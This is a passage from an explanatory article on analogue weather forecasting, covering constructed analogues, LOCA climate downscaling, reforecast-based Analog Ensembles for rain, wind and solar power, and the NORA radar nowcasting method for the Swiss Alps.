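| Seasonal temperature | About 0.25 |
| Seasonal rain | About 0.1 |

Much of the soil moisture score comes from how slowly soil moisture changes. Van den Dool and colleagues estimate that its anomalies correlate at about 0.82 from one month to the next. If the correlation falls by the same factor each month, persistence would score about 0.67 over the two months that these forecasts span. The method did beat persistence for summer evaporation, temperature and rain, although van den Dool and colleagues call the rain scores "next to useless".

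### Does a sum evolve like its parts?

The forecast assumes that the system is *linear*, so that the evolution of a sum is the sum of the evolutions. Soil moisture comes close. Van den Dool and colleagues approximate its anomaly w by

dw/dt = P − cw

where P is the rainfall anomaly and c is about 0.22 per month. Without further rain anomalies, every surplus or deficit shrinks by the same fraction each month, whatever its size. If one year begins 20 millimetres too wet and another 40 too dry, their sum begins 20 too dry and stays equal to the sum of the two. The approximation fails in the cold season, when temperature controls evaporation, and in very wet periods, when runoff is not proportional to the moisture.

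Advection makes the equations for the wind nonlinear. If two flows have strengths a and b, a squared term for their sum contains a² + b² + 2ab, and adding their separate evolutions leaves out the 2ab. This missing part grows with the strength of the anomalies, and its effects accumulate over time, so the method suits weak anomalies, short leads and slowly varying fields such as ocean temperature better than storms several days ahead. Linear relations between fields still hold when past states are added. For example, the large-scale wind is nearly proportional to the pressure gradient, so a sum of past pressure maps still fits the sum of their winds.

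A forecaster can check whether a system is linear by finding past states whose anomalies resemble x and others whose anomalies resemble −x, then adding the anomalies that followed. In a linear system these should cancel, because reversing every anomaly in a state reverses the anomalies that follow. If x instead becomes 0.8x + 0.1x² after one step, a start at 1 leads to 0.9 and a start at −1 leads to −0.7. Half their sum is 0.1, which is the contribution of the squared term.

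The check misses some nonlinearity. If x becomes 0.8x − 0.1x³, starting values of 1 and −1 lead to 0.7 and −0.7, which cancel, but a starting value of 2 leads to 0.8 instead of the 1.4 expected from a linear rule. Comparing weak and strong versions of the same pattern would detect this.

Constructed analogues rely heavily on negative weights, which reverse a past state's departures from normal. In the soil moisture example for April 2000, the weights added up to −0.25 and their absolute values to 3.90, so slightly more than half of the total absolute weight was negative. The Pacific forecast from November 1996 gave 1989 a positive weight and 1972, an El Niño year, an equally large negative one. This treated a warm event as the reverse of a cold one, although warm events tend to be stronger and to end sooner. The problem is worse for daily rain, because a day with 50 millimetres more rain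 than normal has no opposite.

### The same forecast as linear regression

*Constructed Analogs and Linear Regression* showed that the standard versions of the constructed analogue method give exactly the same forecasts as linear regression, so the method can overfit, meaning it can fit accidents of the past record that will not recur. Van den Dool and colleagues had concluded that it could not, because they chose the weights without reference to the quantity they wanted to forecast.

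Let the columns of S be the successors of the past states in the columns of X. Regression finds the matrix that best turns past states into their successors, SXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, and multiplies it by x. If there are more past states than numbers to match, the smallest weights that reproduce x are α = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹x, so the constructed forecast Sα equals the regression forecast. In the toy archive, a regression on all four states predicts the next value as 0.869 times the first number minus 0.519 times the second, which gives 0.61. The smallest exact weights also give 0.61.

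The ridge and the reduction to patterns also correspond to regression methods, namely ridge regression and principal component regression. In an example for the tropical Pacific, adding more predictors produced forecasts with large swings and little skill even at long leads, which is typical of overfitting. Van den Dool and colleagues had noticed that their own forecasts often had large anomalies where skill was low. Constructed analogues are therefore a convenient way to carry out a regression and show which past years contribute, but they do not get more out of a short record than regression can.

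### Adding local detail to climate projections

The method's largest use is *downscaling*, which estimates the local conditions that go with coarse ones rather than forecasting from a present state. Global climate models typically divide the Earth into cells 100 to 250 kilometres wide, too coarse for a river basin or a mountain range. A detailed regional model can estimate the local conditions from physics, but this takes a lot of computing.

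Hidalgo, Dettinger and Cayan (2008), in *Downscaling with Constructed Analogues*, adapted the method to daily rain and temperature over the United States. For each day to be downscaled, they

1. collected past days within 45 days of the same calendar date, 2,275 in all from 25 years;
2. chose the 30 whose coarse maps had the smallest root-mean-square difference from the target;
3. found the least-squares weights that combined those 30 coarse maps into the target;
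4. applied the weights to the detailed maps of the same 30 days, on a grid of about 12 kilometres.

The climate model supplies each day's large-scale weather, so the method doesn't need to assume that the past days would have evolved alike. It does assume that a sum of coarse maps from past days corresponds to the same sum of the detailed maps from those days. That holds exactly if each coarse value is an average of the detailed values, but many different detailed maps have the same averages, so matching the coarse map doesn't guarantee the right detail.

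Hidalgo and colleagues tested the method on 25 other years, using coarsened observations in place of a climate model. It captured about half of the daily variation in rain and two thirds in temperature. Its mean squared error was 57% lower than that of the single closest day for temperature and 42% lower for rain. For rain, its error was also 42% lower than that of climatology, so the single closest day was no better than the usual rainfall for the date. The method also produced very light rain on many dry days.

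### Why averaging weakens extremes

Suppose a coarse cell contains two mountains. On one past day, 40 millimetres fell on the first and none on the second, and on another day the reverse happened. Both days have a coarse average of 20. An equal mixture keeps that average but puts 20 millimetres on each mountain, so the wettest place receives half of what it should. Mixing also explains the drizzle. If it rains in Washington and is dry in Arizona, some of the 30 chosen days may have had rain in both, so the mixture may put light rain in Arizona.

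Pierce, Cayan and Thrasher (2014), in *Statistical Downscaling Using Localized Constructed Analogs (LOCA)*, largely removed the averaging. Their method also begins with 30 days, but it picks them separately for each region and compares only places where the weather tends to vary with the weather at the region's reference point. For each cell of a six-kilometre grid, it then selects the one of the 30 days that best matches the target in the surrounding square of 21 by 21 cells, and scales that day's rain, or shifts its temperature, to agree with the model. About 30% of cells border a cell that uses a different day, and there the method blends the days to avoid abrupt edges. The map thus combines pieces of different past days, much as in Van den Dool's 12-hour forecasts for small areas.

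Pierce and colleagues compared LOCA with BCCA, a version of the 30-day average, over the western United States. They coarsened the observations from 1940 to 1969 and tried to recover the lost detail using days from later years.

| | 30-day average (BCCA) | LOCA |
|---|---|---|
| January rain | 15% too low | 0.8% too low |
| Wettest day in 20 years | 24.4% too low | 4.2% too low |
| Day-to-day variation of winter rain | 21% too low | 2% too low |
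| Typical error for extreme hot days | About 1 °C | About 0.5 °C |

The inputs were coarsened observations, so the figures measure only the step from coarse to fine resolution. A climate model also introduces errors, which researchers reduce before that step by *bias correction*, adjusting the model's values so that their distribution over past decades matches the observed one.

### LOCA version 2 and a warmer climate

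Pierce, Cayan and colleagues (2023), in *Future Increases in North American Extreme Precipitation in CMIP6 Downscaled with LOCA*, applied a second version of LOCA to 27 global models, covering the area from central Mexico to southern Canada. They also replaced the rainfall archive. When observers read a gauge at a time other than midnight, the old archive had split the reading between two calendar days, which weakened the heaviest falls before any downscaling began. Under a fairly high emissions scenario, the new projections show that by the end of the century, a daily rainfall that used to occur once in 100 years will occur every 30 to 40 years in the south-eastern United States and the Pacific Northwest.

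Pierce, Cayan and colleagues (2024), in *Release notes for the updated North American LOCA2 precipitation projections*, reported that the first release still made the heaviest rain 5 to 10% too weak in some places, mainly in summer from the Gulf of California north to eastern Washington. They also traced a shortage of wet days to the drizzle correction, which set a coarse cell to zero if its rain fell below a threshold. Every small cell inside it then had to stay dry, even where a local shower would have been realistic. A release in September 2024 added another bias correction at the end of the process. The US Geological Survey then recalculated its statistics of extreme rain, according to its *Revised CMIP6 LOCA2 v20240915 precipitation extreme metrics*. The original statistics had supported the government's Fifth National Climate Assessment.

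The larger uncertainty is whether past days can represent a warmer climate. Hidalgo and colleagues warned that good matches might become harder to find as the century goes on, although in their first trial, with one climate model and one scenario, the fit did not deteriorate by 2100. LOCA reduces the problem for temperature by downscaling the average warming separately from the daily anomalies, but it still assumes that the relation between coarse and local weather stays the same. LOCA2-Hybrid, a version for California on a three-kilometre grid that UC San Diego distributes alongside the North American data, loosens that assumption. Kalansky (2023) explains in *CMIP6 Downscaled Precipitation* that it searches both observed days and weather patterns that a detailed regional model simulated for the end of the century.

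## Why match past forecasts instead of past weather?

In LOCA, a climate model supplies the large-scale weather and past days supply the local detail. Weather forecasters can likewise use a numerical model to predict the large-scale flow for the day after tomorrow, then search the archive for the local weather that occurred under similar flow. The analogue doesn't have to stay close to the real atmosphere for two days, because the model has already predicted how the flow will change over that time. Chaos still limits the forecast, but only through errors in the model's prediction.

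Kruizinga and Allan Murphy gave an early example in *Use of an Analogue Procedure to Formulate Objective Probabilistic Temperature Forecasts in the Netherlands* (1983). They compared a model's forecast map of the 500 hectopascal height with past maps, and turned the temperatures measured on the most similar days into probabilities. For example, if 12 of the 30 most similar days were warmer than 20 °C, the chance of exceeding 20 °C is 40%.

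Some newer systems work similarly. *Analogue Forecast System for Daily Precipitation Prediction Using Autoencoder Feature Extraction* (2025) describes a system for Hong Kong that uses a neural network to compress the maps before comparing them. It finds the 25 past days most like the latest ECMWF forecast and derives a rain category from them. Forecasters can look up each of those days, but the result depends heavily on the accuracy of the ECMWF forecast.

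### Two steps instead of one

Searching past weather for days that resemble a forecast carries the model's errors into the result. If the model always predicts too much rain, the search finds days that really were that wet. *Reforecasts* (Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen, 2006) describes a two-step search that avoids this. The forecaster first looks for past forecasts by the same model, for the same lead time, that resemble today's. The weather observed on those dates then becomes the ensemble.

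Suppose that a model predicts 12 millimetres of rain for tomorrow, and the archive holds five past days.

| Past day | Model's forecast (mm) | Observed rain (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 6 |
| B | 13 | 8 |
| C | 12 | 3 |
| D | 20 | 12 |
| E | 19 | 11 |

A one-step search picks D and E, when about 12 millimetres fell, and predicts 11.5 millimetres. A two-step search picks A, B and C, when the model predicted about 12 millimetres, and predicts an average of 5.7 millimetres, with a two in three chance of more than 5. The two-step search doesn't require working out why the model is too wet, or running it again to get the probability.

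The second step also adds detail that the model lacks, because the observations can come from a single rain gauge or from a map much finer than the model's grid. Medford, Oregon, lies in the rain shadow of coastal mountains that are too narrow for a coarse model to represent, so the model often predicts too much rain there. The observations from past dates lower the forecast. Near Mount Shasta, in northern California, the same model predicts too little rain, and the observations raise the forecast.

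Hamill and Whitaker (2006), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasts Based on Reforecast Analogs*, explain that with an almost endless archive and a stable climate, a forecaster could find many past forecasts practically identical to today's. The weather observed on those dates would give the correct probabilities even if the model were faulty. If the model had no skill, the dates would be a random sample and the forecast would equal climatology. As the model improved, the observed values would draw closer together and the probabilities would remain just as reliable.

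An archive that long is as impossible to get for global forecasts as for global weather maps. Hamill and Whitaker therefore matched only the ensemble-average forecast near the place of interest, usually for one variable.

### Twenty-five years of rain forecasts

Ordinary archives of past forecasts are a poor source of matches because weather services keep changing their models. Hamill and his colleagues instead produced *reforecasts*, which are forecasts for past dates made with one fixed model. They used the 1998 version of the US global model, at a coarse resolution of about 200 kilometres, to run 15 forecasts up to 15 days ahead from every day since 1979.

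Hamill and Whitaker used the years 1979 to 2003 to forecast 24-hour rainfall over the United States. For each small region, they

1. took the ensemble's average rain forecast at 16 points, spaced about 250 kilometres apart in a square around the region;
2. compared it with past forecasts for the same lead time, made within 45 days of the same calendar date in the other years;
3. kept the dates with the smallest root-mean-square difference, between 10 and 75 of them;
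4. read the rain that fell on those dates from a 32-kilometre map, and used the share of dates above a threshold as the probability.

They kept the probabilities only for the middle of the square and moved the square along to cover the country. Because "other years" included later ones, each forecast in the test used more data than a forecaster would have had at the time.

They scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% followed by rain scores 0.09. The table gives skill against climatology, so a negative number means the usual frequency for the place and season would have been a better forecast.

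| Method | Over 2.5 mm, day 1 | Day 3 | Day 6 | Over 25 mm, day 1 | Day 3 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.26 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Ensemble with adjusted amounts | 0.26 | 0.06 | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Analogues | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The raw ensemble was worse than climatology from the second day, but with analogues the same model still had some skill on the sixth. Hamill and Whitaker compared the gain to that from many years of model development by a large staff.

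The second row shows why bias correction of the kind used in downscaling is not enough. In northern Mississippi in August, heavy rain fell more often than the model predicted, so bias correction raised a forecast of 30 millimetres to about 45. But the heaviest rain seldom fell on the days when the model predicted the most, and the average fall after a heavy forecast was lower than the forecast, so the correction should have lowered it. Analogues avoid this error because they use the rain that followed similar forecasts, not the overall frequency of rain.

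Logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve of probability to all the past forecasts at once, scored about the same as the analogues. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the long record of the model's errors rather than the search for analogues. The analogue method took less computing, though, and one set of dates gives the probability of any amount, whereas regression needs a new curve for each threshold.

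The scores somewhat overstate the skill of all the methods, because wet places count for more than dry ones. For heavy winter rain one day ahead, the national skill score was about 0.27, but far less than half the country reached that score.

Hamill and colleagues found that analogues from the old model also had much more skill than the newer operational US ensemble in the winters of 2002 and 2003, especially for heavy rain, even though the ensemble used a finer grid. In *New Experimental PQPF products from CDC*, Whitaker, Hamill and Wei reported an advantage of two to three days of lead time in some cases.

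In forecasts four to six days ahead for a West Coast storm in late December 1996, no member of the raw ensemble predicted more than 100 millimetres of rain anywhere in Washington State. The 75 analogues gave some chance of that much rain there, and their high probabilities were concentrated along the Cascades and the Sierra Nevada, close to where the heaviest rain fell.

### How long an archive, and how large a region?

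A long archive helps more when the event is unusual. For rain above 2.5 millimetres, Hamill and colleagues gained little by using 24 years of reforecasts instead of 3, but above 25 millimetres the gain was notable. *Exploring ensemble forecast calibration issues using reforecast data sets*, a study of a newer ECMWF model, found similar results for statistical correction in general. Short records were enough for light rain and for temperature a few days ahead, while long ones helped most with heavy rain and temperature at longer leads.

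The best search region grows with lead time. Hamill and Whitaker tried matching only the four central points instead of all sixteen. For heavy rain one day ahead, skill rose from 0.173 to 0.186, but for light rain six days ahead it fell from 0.087 to 0.079. They traced the difference to errors in where the forecasts placed the rain. In summer, a one-day rain forecast for a given point agreed best with the rain observed at a point about 155 kilometres away, on average. By the fifth day the distance was about 275 kilometres, so a forecast had to match over a wider area to be informative.

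They also tested extra variables. Adding the total moisture in the air column, weighted 30% against 70% for rain, helped slightly, mostly in the warm season. Adding surface temperature and wind, without adjusting their weights, reduced first-day skill for light rain from 0.403 to 0.380. At longer lead times, matching each of the 15 ensemble members separately worked less well than matching their average, probably because averaging smooths out the unpredictable detail.

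### The Analog Ensemble

Hamill and Whitaker started with 15 model runs and averaged them. Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic weather prediction with an analog ensemble*, started with a single run. Their *Analog Ensemble* treats each place and lead time separately, so it compares a 42-hour forecast for one station only with past 42-hour forecasts for that station. As Eckel and Delle Monache (2015) summarise it in *A Hybrid, NWP-Analog Ensemble*, the method finds similar past predictions by the same model, looks up the observation that verified each one, and uses those observations as the members of today's ensemble.

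The distance between today's forecast F, for time t, and a past forecast A, for time t′, is

d = Σ (wᵢ/σᵢ) · √[ Σ (Fᵢ(t+j) − Aᵢ(t′+j))² ]

The outer sum runs over the variables i, such as wind speed, wind direction and temperature. The inner sum runs over a short window of time steps j around the target, usually from one step before to one step after. Dividing by σᵢ, the standard deviation of past forecasts of that variable, puts metres per second and degrees on a common scale. The weight wᵢ reflects how much the variable matters for the quantity the forecaster wants to predict.

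The window distinguishes a rising wind from a falling one at the same speed, as the lists of recent values do in time-delay embedding. Suppose today's forecast has winds of 6, 8 and 10 metres per second at three successive times, with a steady temperature of 15 °C. Past forecast P had winds of 7, 8 and 9 metres per second at 19 °C, and past forecast Q had winds of 10, 8 and 6 metres per second at 15 °C. Suppose also that the standard deviations are 3 metres per second for wind speed and 5 °C for temperature.

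| | Wind part | Temperature part | Distance, equal weights of 1 | Distance, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (rising wind, warmer) | 0.47 | 1.39 | 1.86 | 0.65 |
| Q (falling wind, same temperature) | 1.89 | 0 | 1.89 | 1.51 |

Q is a perfect match at the middle time. Over the whole window, P and Q are almost equally close with equal weights, but P is clearly closer when wind has more weight. A forecaster predicting wind would probably prefer P.

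Delle Monache and colleagues tested the Analog Ensemble on wind speed 10 metres above the ground and temperature at 2 metres, up to 48 hours ahead. They used forecasts from a Canadian global model and observations from 550 stations across the United States between 23 April and 31 July 2011. The archive covered only the preceding 12 to 15 months. They compared the method with a statistically corrected Canadian regional ensemble of 21 model runs, and with logistic regression applied to the single forecast. The Analog Ensemble was reliable, its spread varied with the size of the errors across weather situations, and its skill equalled or exceeded that of both other methods.

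The test covered one spring and summer. A year of daily forecasts gives only about 365 candidates for each station and lead time, so an ensemble of 21 analogues uses more than one in twenty of them, and on an unusual day some of the matches must be poor. Even so, one model run with a year of archived forecasts did as well as 21 model runs. A weather service could use the computing time it saves to run a single forecast on a finer grid.

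### Wind farms and solar plants

Hamill and colleagues suggested that the owner of a wind turbine could collect the winds measured there after similar forecasts. An operator can also archive the power that the turbine produced. Below its maximum output, a turbine's power rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so a wind forecast that is 10% too high gives a power forecast about 33% too high. Power records already include the effects of hills, neighbouring turbines and the machine itself, so the operator doesn't need a separate formula to convert wind into electricity.

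In *Predictor-weighting strategies for probabilistic wind power forecasting with an analog ensemble*, Junk, Delle Monache, Alessandrini and colleagues (2015) searched for the combination of variables and weights that gave the lowest error in past probability forecasts at five wind farms in Europe and the United States. The optimised weights improved the forecasts by up to 20% over a version that matched only wind speed and direction at 10 metres. The best combination varied from farm to farm with the terrain and local winds, which suggests that operators cannot simply copy weights from elsewhere.

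In several countries, solar producers pay penalties proportional to the errors in their day-ahead forecasts, according to *An Application of an Analog Ensemble for Short-Term Solar Power Forecasting*. In *An analog ensemble for short-term probabilistic solar power forecast*, Alessandrini, Delle Monache, Sperati and Cervone (2015) tested the Analog Ensemble at three solar farms in Italy. They compared it with quantile regression, which fits separate curves for the low, middle and high parts of the range, and with an ensemble of the 20 most recent measurements at the same hour. The Analog Ensemble and quantile regression performed about equally in common conditions, but the Analog Ensemble did better for rare events and when the Sun was low in the sky.

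### What happens when the model changes

All these methods assume that the model makes the same kinds of error today as it did in the archived forecasts. When a weather service upgrades its model, the assumption fails, and last year's forecasts may contain errors that the new model no longer makes.

Waiting a year to build a new archive is often not enough. Hamill and colleagues calculated the model's average temperature error about 1.5 kilometres above Kansas City separately for each of 23 years. For most lead times and seasons, the single-year estimates varied by more than the size of the error, so a forecaster with one year of data could easily correct in the wrong direction.

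The remedy is to run the new model over past dates, but weather services are reluctant to use their computers for this. Hamill and colleagues proposed running a second forecast with half the resolution, half the levels and half the members of the main one, which would need about a thirty-second of the computing. Sixteen years of reforecasts with this version would take as much computing as six months of the main forecast. The service would keep the smaller model fixed for a few years, then replace it and its archive of reforecasts, while continuing to improve the main model. The team's own reforecasts ran on a cluster of personal computers that cost about $90,000, including storage.

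Better models do not remove the need for reforecasts. In the ECMWF study, reforecasts greatly improved the forecasts of a newer and better model than the 1998 one, and the corrected forecasts from the newer model were the best of all. In its case for producing reforecasts, NOAA, the US agency responsible for weather forecasting, estimated that the gain was equivalent to about a decade of progress in numerical weather prediction. The gain is largest for rain, surface temperature and wind near the ground, where models have large systematic errors. For the 500 hectopascal height, where those errors are small, a newer model is probably better than an old one with corrections.

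### Rare events

Every ensemble member is a past observation, so these methods can never predict a record. They also tend to underpredict events well short of a record.

When today's forecast is extreme, the closest past forecasts are usually less extreme. In the December 1996 storm, the model predicted more rain near Mount Shasta than in any of its past forecasts, so the matches came from weaker storms. The observed amounts on those dates were often heavier than the model had predicted, which made up part of the shortfall, but only because the model usually underpredicts rain there.

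The second reason applies to ordinary heavy rain. Light rain is more common than heavy rain, so an archive contains more forecasts of 22 millimetres than of 28. The closest matches to a forecast of 25 are therefore mostly lighter forecasts, and the rain that followed them also tends to be lighter. Hamill and Whitaker corrected this by comparing ranks instead of amounts. If today's forecast is the 100th heaviest for the place and season, the 90th and the 110th heaviest are equally close, whatever the amounts. For light rain one day ahead, skill rose from 0.403 to 0.420 and the probabilities became much more reliable. For heavy rain, skill fell slightly, from 0.182 to 0.173, because the forecasts were more reliable but less decisive.

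Alessandrini, Sperati and Delle Monache (2019) addressed the first problem in *Improving the Analog Ensemble Wind Speed Forecasts for Rare Events*. They subtracted the average of the matched past forecasts from today's forecast, multiplied the difference by the slope of a line fitted to past forecasts and observations, and added the result to the ensemble. Suppose today's forecast is 20 metres per second, the matched forecasts averaged 16, the winds that followed averaged 15, and the slope is 0.9. The correction is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which raises the ensemble average from 15 to 18.6. The formula resembles the locally linear method and can give values outside the range of the archive. It assumes the line still holds for winds stronger than those used to fit it.

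A longer archive also helps, though reforecasts seldom go back far enough. ECMWF's reforecast archive is too short to hold good analogues for the rarest circulation patterns, according to a European Geosciences Union blog post on forecasts of weather extremes. Forecasters can also look at the upper end of the ensemble instead of its average. Training material from the US Weather Prediction Center describes a product, based on Hamill and Whitaker's method, for days when rare heavy rain is possible. It shows the rainfall amount reached on no more than 10% of the matched dates.

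### Keeping neighbouring places consistent

Separate searches for neighbouring regions can pick different dates, which leaves jumps in the probability map along the boundaries. Hamill and Whitaker smoothed these jumps by averaging the probabilities from the search regions that overlap at each point, up to nine of them, with more weight on regions centred nearby. For heavy rain one day ahead, this raised the skill of the rank method from 0.173 to 0.183, which made up for the skill lost by ranking. For light rain, it raised the skill from 0.420 to 0.426.

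Smooth probabilities still don't show whether two places will be wet at the same time, which river forecasters need to know. The Analog Ensemble has this problem too when run on a grid, because each point has its own list of dates. Suppose three members give 2, 8 and 5 millimetres in one valley and 9, 1 and 4 in the next. Added member by member, the totals are 11, 9 and 9, so a total above 15 seems to be no danger.

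The *Schaake shuffle*, which Clark and colleagues published in 2004, reorders the members to follow the pattern of past days. If the two valleys were both driest on one past day, both in the middle on another and both wettest on a third, the forecaster pairs 2 with 1, 5 with 4, and 8 with 9. The totals become 3, 9 and 17, and the chance of a total above 15 rises from zero to one in three. Each valley's own forecast stays the same. The pairing is only as good as the choice of past days, because a different kind of storm would link the valleys differently.

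Another solution is to take a whole region from the same date. *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling* (2026) does this to add kilometre-scale detail to ECMWF's global forecast. Its archive holds 1,000 past dates, each with eight global-model fields at 256 points and a compressed map of the regional detail missing from the global model. For a new forecast, the program finds the 64 closest dates and draws 20 of them at random. Each drawn date's map is the starting point for one ensemble member, and a neural network turns it into detail that suits the present forecast. The network adds no randomness, so the ensemble members differ only because they start from different dates.

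### Forecasting the difference from an analogue

A model and an archive can also work together while the forecast is running. Chou proposed the idea in 1979, and Ren, Chou and colleagues (2009), in *Theoretical Basis and Application of an Analogue-Dynamical Model in the Lorenz System*, tested it. Let x be the real state, M(x) the change that the model calculates and E(x) the part that it gets wrong. The real atmosphere then follows

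dx/dt = M(x) + E(x)

A past analogue a followed the same law, and its later course is on record. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

d(x − a)/dt = M(x) − M(a) + E(x) − E(a)

An ordinary model leaves out the error term E(x). Ren and colleagues instead forecast the difference x − a between the state and its analogue, leaving out E(x) − E(a), and added the result to the recorded course of the analogue. The model's error cancels completely if it is constant, and nearly cancels if it varies smoothly with the state and the two states stay close.

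They tried this on Lorenz's three-variable model, with 30 simulated years as the archive and 1,675 forecasts from the next five years. They gave the forecasting model slightly wrong parameters and measured how long its forecasts followed the true course. The figures here count 20 computer steps as one day, as they did.

| Error in the model | Model alone | Model with analogue | Cases in which the analogue helped |
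|---|---|---|---|
| r too large by 1 (true value 28) | 12 days | 25 days | 97% |
| r too large by 0.1 | 25 days | 32 days | 80% |
| r too large by 0.01 | 37 days | 35 days | 37% |
| All three parameters too large by 0.1 | 18 days | 30 days | 94% |

The analogue helped most when the model was poor, and slightly worsened the forecast when the model was nearly perfect. One likely reason is that E(x) − E(a) can be larger than E(x) once the analogue has diverged. Ren and colleagues suggest switching to new analogues during the forecast. The experiment had favourable conditions, with perfect observations and a system simple enough that 30 years of data contained very close matches. Ren and colleagues describe the results of earlier trials with a real monthly forecasting model only as encouraging and preliminary.

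### Cheap ensembles and machine-learned forecasts

The Analog Ensemble was attractive in 2013 partly because a conventional ensemble needed many model runs. Machine-learned weather models have weakened that argument. ECMWF put a 51-member machine-learned ensemble into daily operation on 1 July 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% over leading physical models on many measures, including surface temperature (ECMWF, 2025). *Publication Notice*, from CW3E, a research centre for western US weather, describes a 540-member ensemble that runs in five minutes on one graphics processor.

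A larger ensemble does not remove a systematic error that all its members share, and a global model still lacks the detail of a single hillside. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) found that correcting forecasts against observations also works for machine-learned models, though it used methods other than analogues. The two-step search could use machine-learned forecasts too, since it needs only a consistent set of past forecasts and the matching observations.

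Machine-learned models can produce a set of reforecasts with much less computing, but a model trained on the weather of 1979 to 2015 will probably forecast those years better than new ones. The errors of analogues from the training years would then be too small, and the ensemble would be overconfident. Reforecasts from later years avoid this problem but leave a shorter archive, which matters most for heavy rain and other rare events.

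## Can past radar images forecast rain over the next few hours?

The Analog Ensemble and similar methods need a forecast from a weather model, which takes time to produce. *The potential of radar-based ensemble forecasts for flash-flood early warning* (Liechti, Panziera and colleagues, 2013) reports that COSMO-2, a detailed Swiss model, needed 2.5 hours to take in the observations and to calculate and send out a forecast, and started a new one only every three hours. The forecasts were therefore three to five hours old by the time a river forecaster could use them, which is long enough for a thunderstorm to form, flood a valley and disappear.

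Forecasting from minutes to about six hours ahead, or *nowcasting*, usually starts from weather radar. A radar sends out microwave pulses and measures the echoes from raindrops. In Switzerland, this gives a map of rain every five minutes at one-kilometre resolution. The maps contain errors, especially in mountains, where ridges block the beam and the ground also returns echoes. Rain gauges are more accurate, but each one measures rain over only a few square decimetres.

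### Moving the rain along

The crudest nowcast keeps the latest radar image unchanged, which forecasters call *Eulerian persistence*. A better one, *Lagrangian persistence*, or extrapolation, moves the image along its recent path. Let R be the rain rate at a point, and u and v the eastward and northward speeds of the rain pattern. If the pattern moves without changing, then

∂R/∂t + u·∂R/∂x + v·∂R/∂y = 0

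The program gets R from the last few images and has to find u and v, but one equation cannot determine two unknowns. For example, when a long, straight band of rain slides along its own length, the image hardly changes, so the program cannot detect the movement. Nowcasting programs therefore assume that neighbouring points move at similar speeds, and find the smooth field of motion that best carries one image onto the next.

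If a band of rain 30 kilometres west of a town moves east at 60 kilometres an hour, extrapolation predicts that it will arrive in half an hour at its present intensity. But real rain can grow or decay along the way, so the zero on the right-hand side of the equation should be a term S for that change. If the band weakens by half every hour, a forecast without S predicts twice the actual intensity after one hour and eight times after three. Atencia and Zawadzki (2015) point out in *A Comparison of Two Techniques for Generating Nowcasting Ensembles* that extrapolation also misses changes in the motion itself.

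S is difficult to calculate, so many systems represent it with random numbers. *STEPS*, the Short-Term Ensemble Prediction System, adds random perturbations to the extrapolated image and repeats this to produce an ensemble of forecasts. *Development and verification of a real-time stochastic precipitation nowcasting system* describes the version that runs at Belgium's weather service. Its perturbations reproduce the tendency of large areas of rain to last longer than small showers.

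Past radar images might show whether rain is more likely to grow over one hillside than another. Random perturbations cannot do this, although they can indicate how uncertain a forecast is. Records of the rain that followed a similar situation already include any growth, decay or change of direction, so the forecaster doesn't need equations for them.

### NORA matches the airflow first

MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, developed *NORA* (Nowcasting of Orographic Rainfall by means of Analogues) for the mountains around Lago Maggiore in southern Switzerland. Panziera and colleagues published the method in 2011. Orographic rain falls when wind pushes moist air up a mountainside, where the air cools and its moisture condenses.

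Liechti and colleagues used an archive of 71 rain events from January 2004 to December 2009, totalling 3,050 hours. MeteoSwiss chose long-lasting, widespread rain and left out isolated thunderstorms. It also required the same instruments and data processing throughout, so that differences between images would reflect the weather and not the equipment.

For each forecast, NORA

1. describes the present airflow by five numbers, which are the strengths of four regional winds and the stability of the air;
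2. finds the 120 past moments with the most similar values;
3. compares the radar images from those moments with the present one, and keeps the 12 most similar;
4. uses the rain that fell in the eight hours after each of the 12 as an ensemble.

Stability measures how strongly the air resists being lifted. For dry air, meteorologists calculate it as

N² = (g/θ)·dθ/dz

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, z is height, and θ is the temperature that the air would have at a standard pressure. If N² is large, air that rises a little sinks back again. If it is negative, the air keeps rising by itself and heavy showers can form. NORA uses a version for moist air, which allows for the heat that condensing water releases.

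According to Foresti, Panziera and colleagues, in *Nowcasting by analogues*, step 3 compares images using four numbers: the average rain over the image, the share of the area where rain is falling, and the change in each over the past two hours. It does not compare them point by point. Without the first two steps, this comparison would be nearly useless. A front crossing the region and a southerly flow steadily pushing moisture against the Alps can produce the same average rain at one moment, but two hours later the front may have gone while the southerly flow is still producing rain.

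The 12 cases, one of which is always the present image held constant, give probabilities only in steps of about 8%, which is coarse for rare, heavy rain. NORA makes no forecast when it can't estimate any of the four winds, because air is then unlikely to be rising over the mountains.

NORA beat Eulerian persistence from one hour ahead, and beat the COSMO-2 weather model up to three or four hours ahead. Persistence has the advantage in the first hour because it starts from the actual rain, whereas NORA, a locally constant method, carries forward the initial mismatch between its past cases and the current rain. After four hours, COSMO-2's calculation of the large-scale flow matters more than the similarity of the past cases.

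These tests searched the whole archive, including events later than the forecast, and left out only the 24 hours after each forecast began. A forecaster working at the time would have had fewer past cases to search. Panziera and colleagues repeated the test using only hours before each forecast, and the results did not differ significantly.

### Why mountains help

Showers can form almost anywhere over a plain, but in mountains the same wind tends to lift air over the same slopes and produce rain in the same places. Panziera and Germann (2008), in *Orographic forcing and Doppler winds, the key for nowcasting heavy precipitation*, report that mountain rain often persists for several hours in distinct patterns, and that the regional wind field shows the same persistence and patterns.

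The same fact makes extrapolation unreliable. Suppose a 50 km/h wind blows over a ridge and rain falls on the windward slope. Individual showers drift with the wind, so a program that follows them forecasts rain 50 kilometres downwind an hour later, perhaps over a valley that stays dry. But new showers keep forming over the slope, so the rain area stays where it was.

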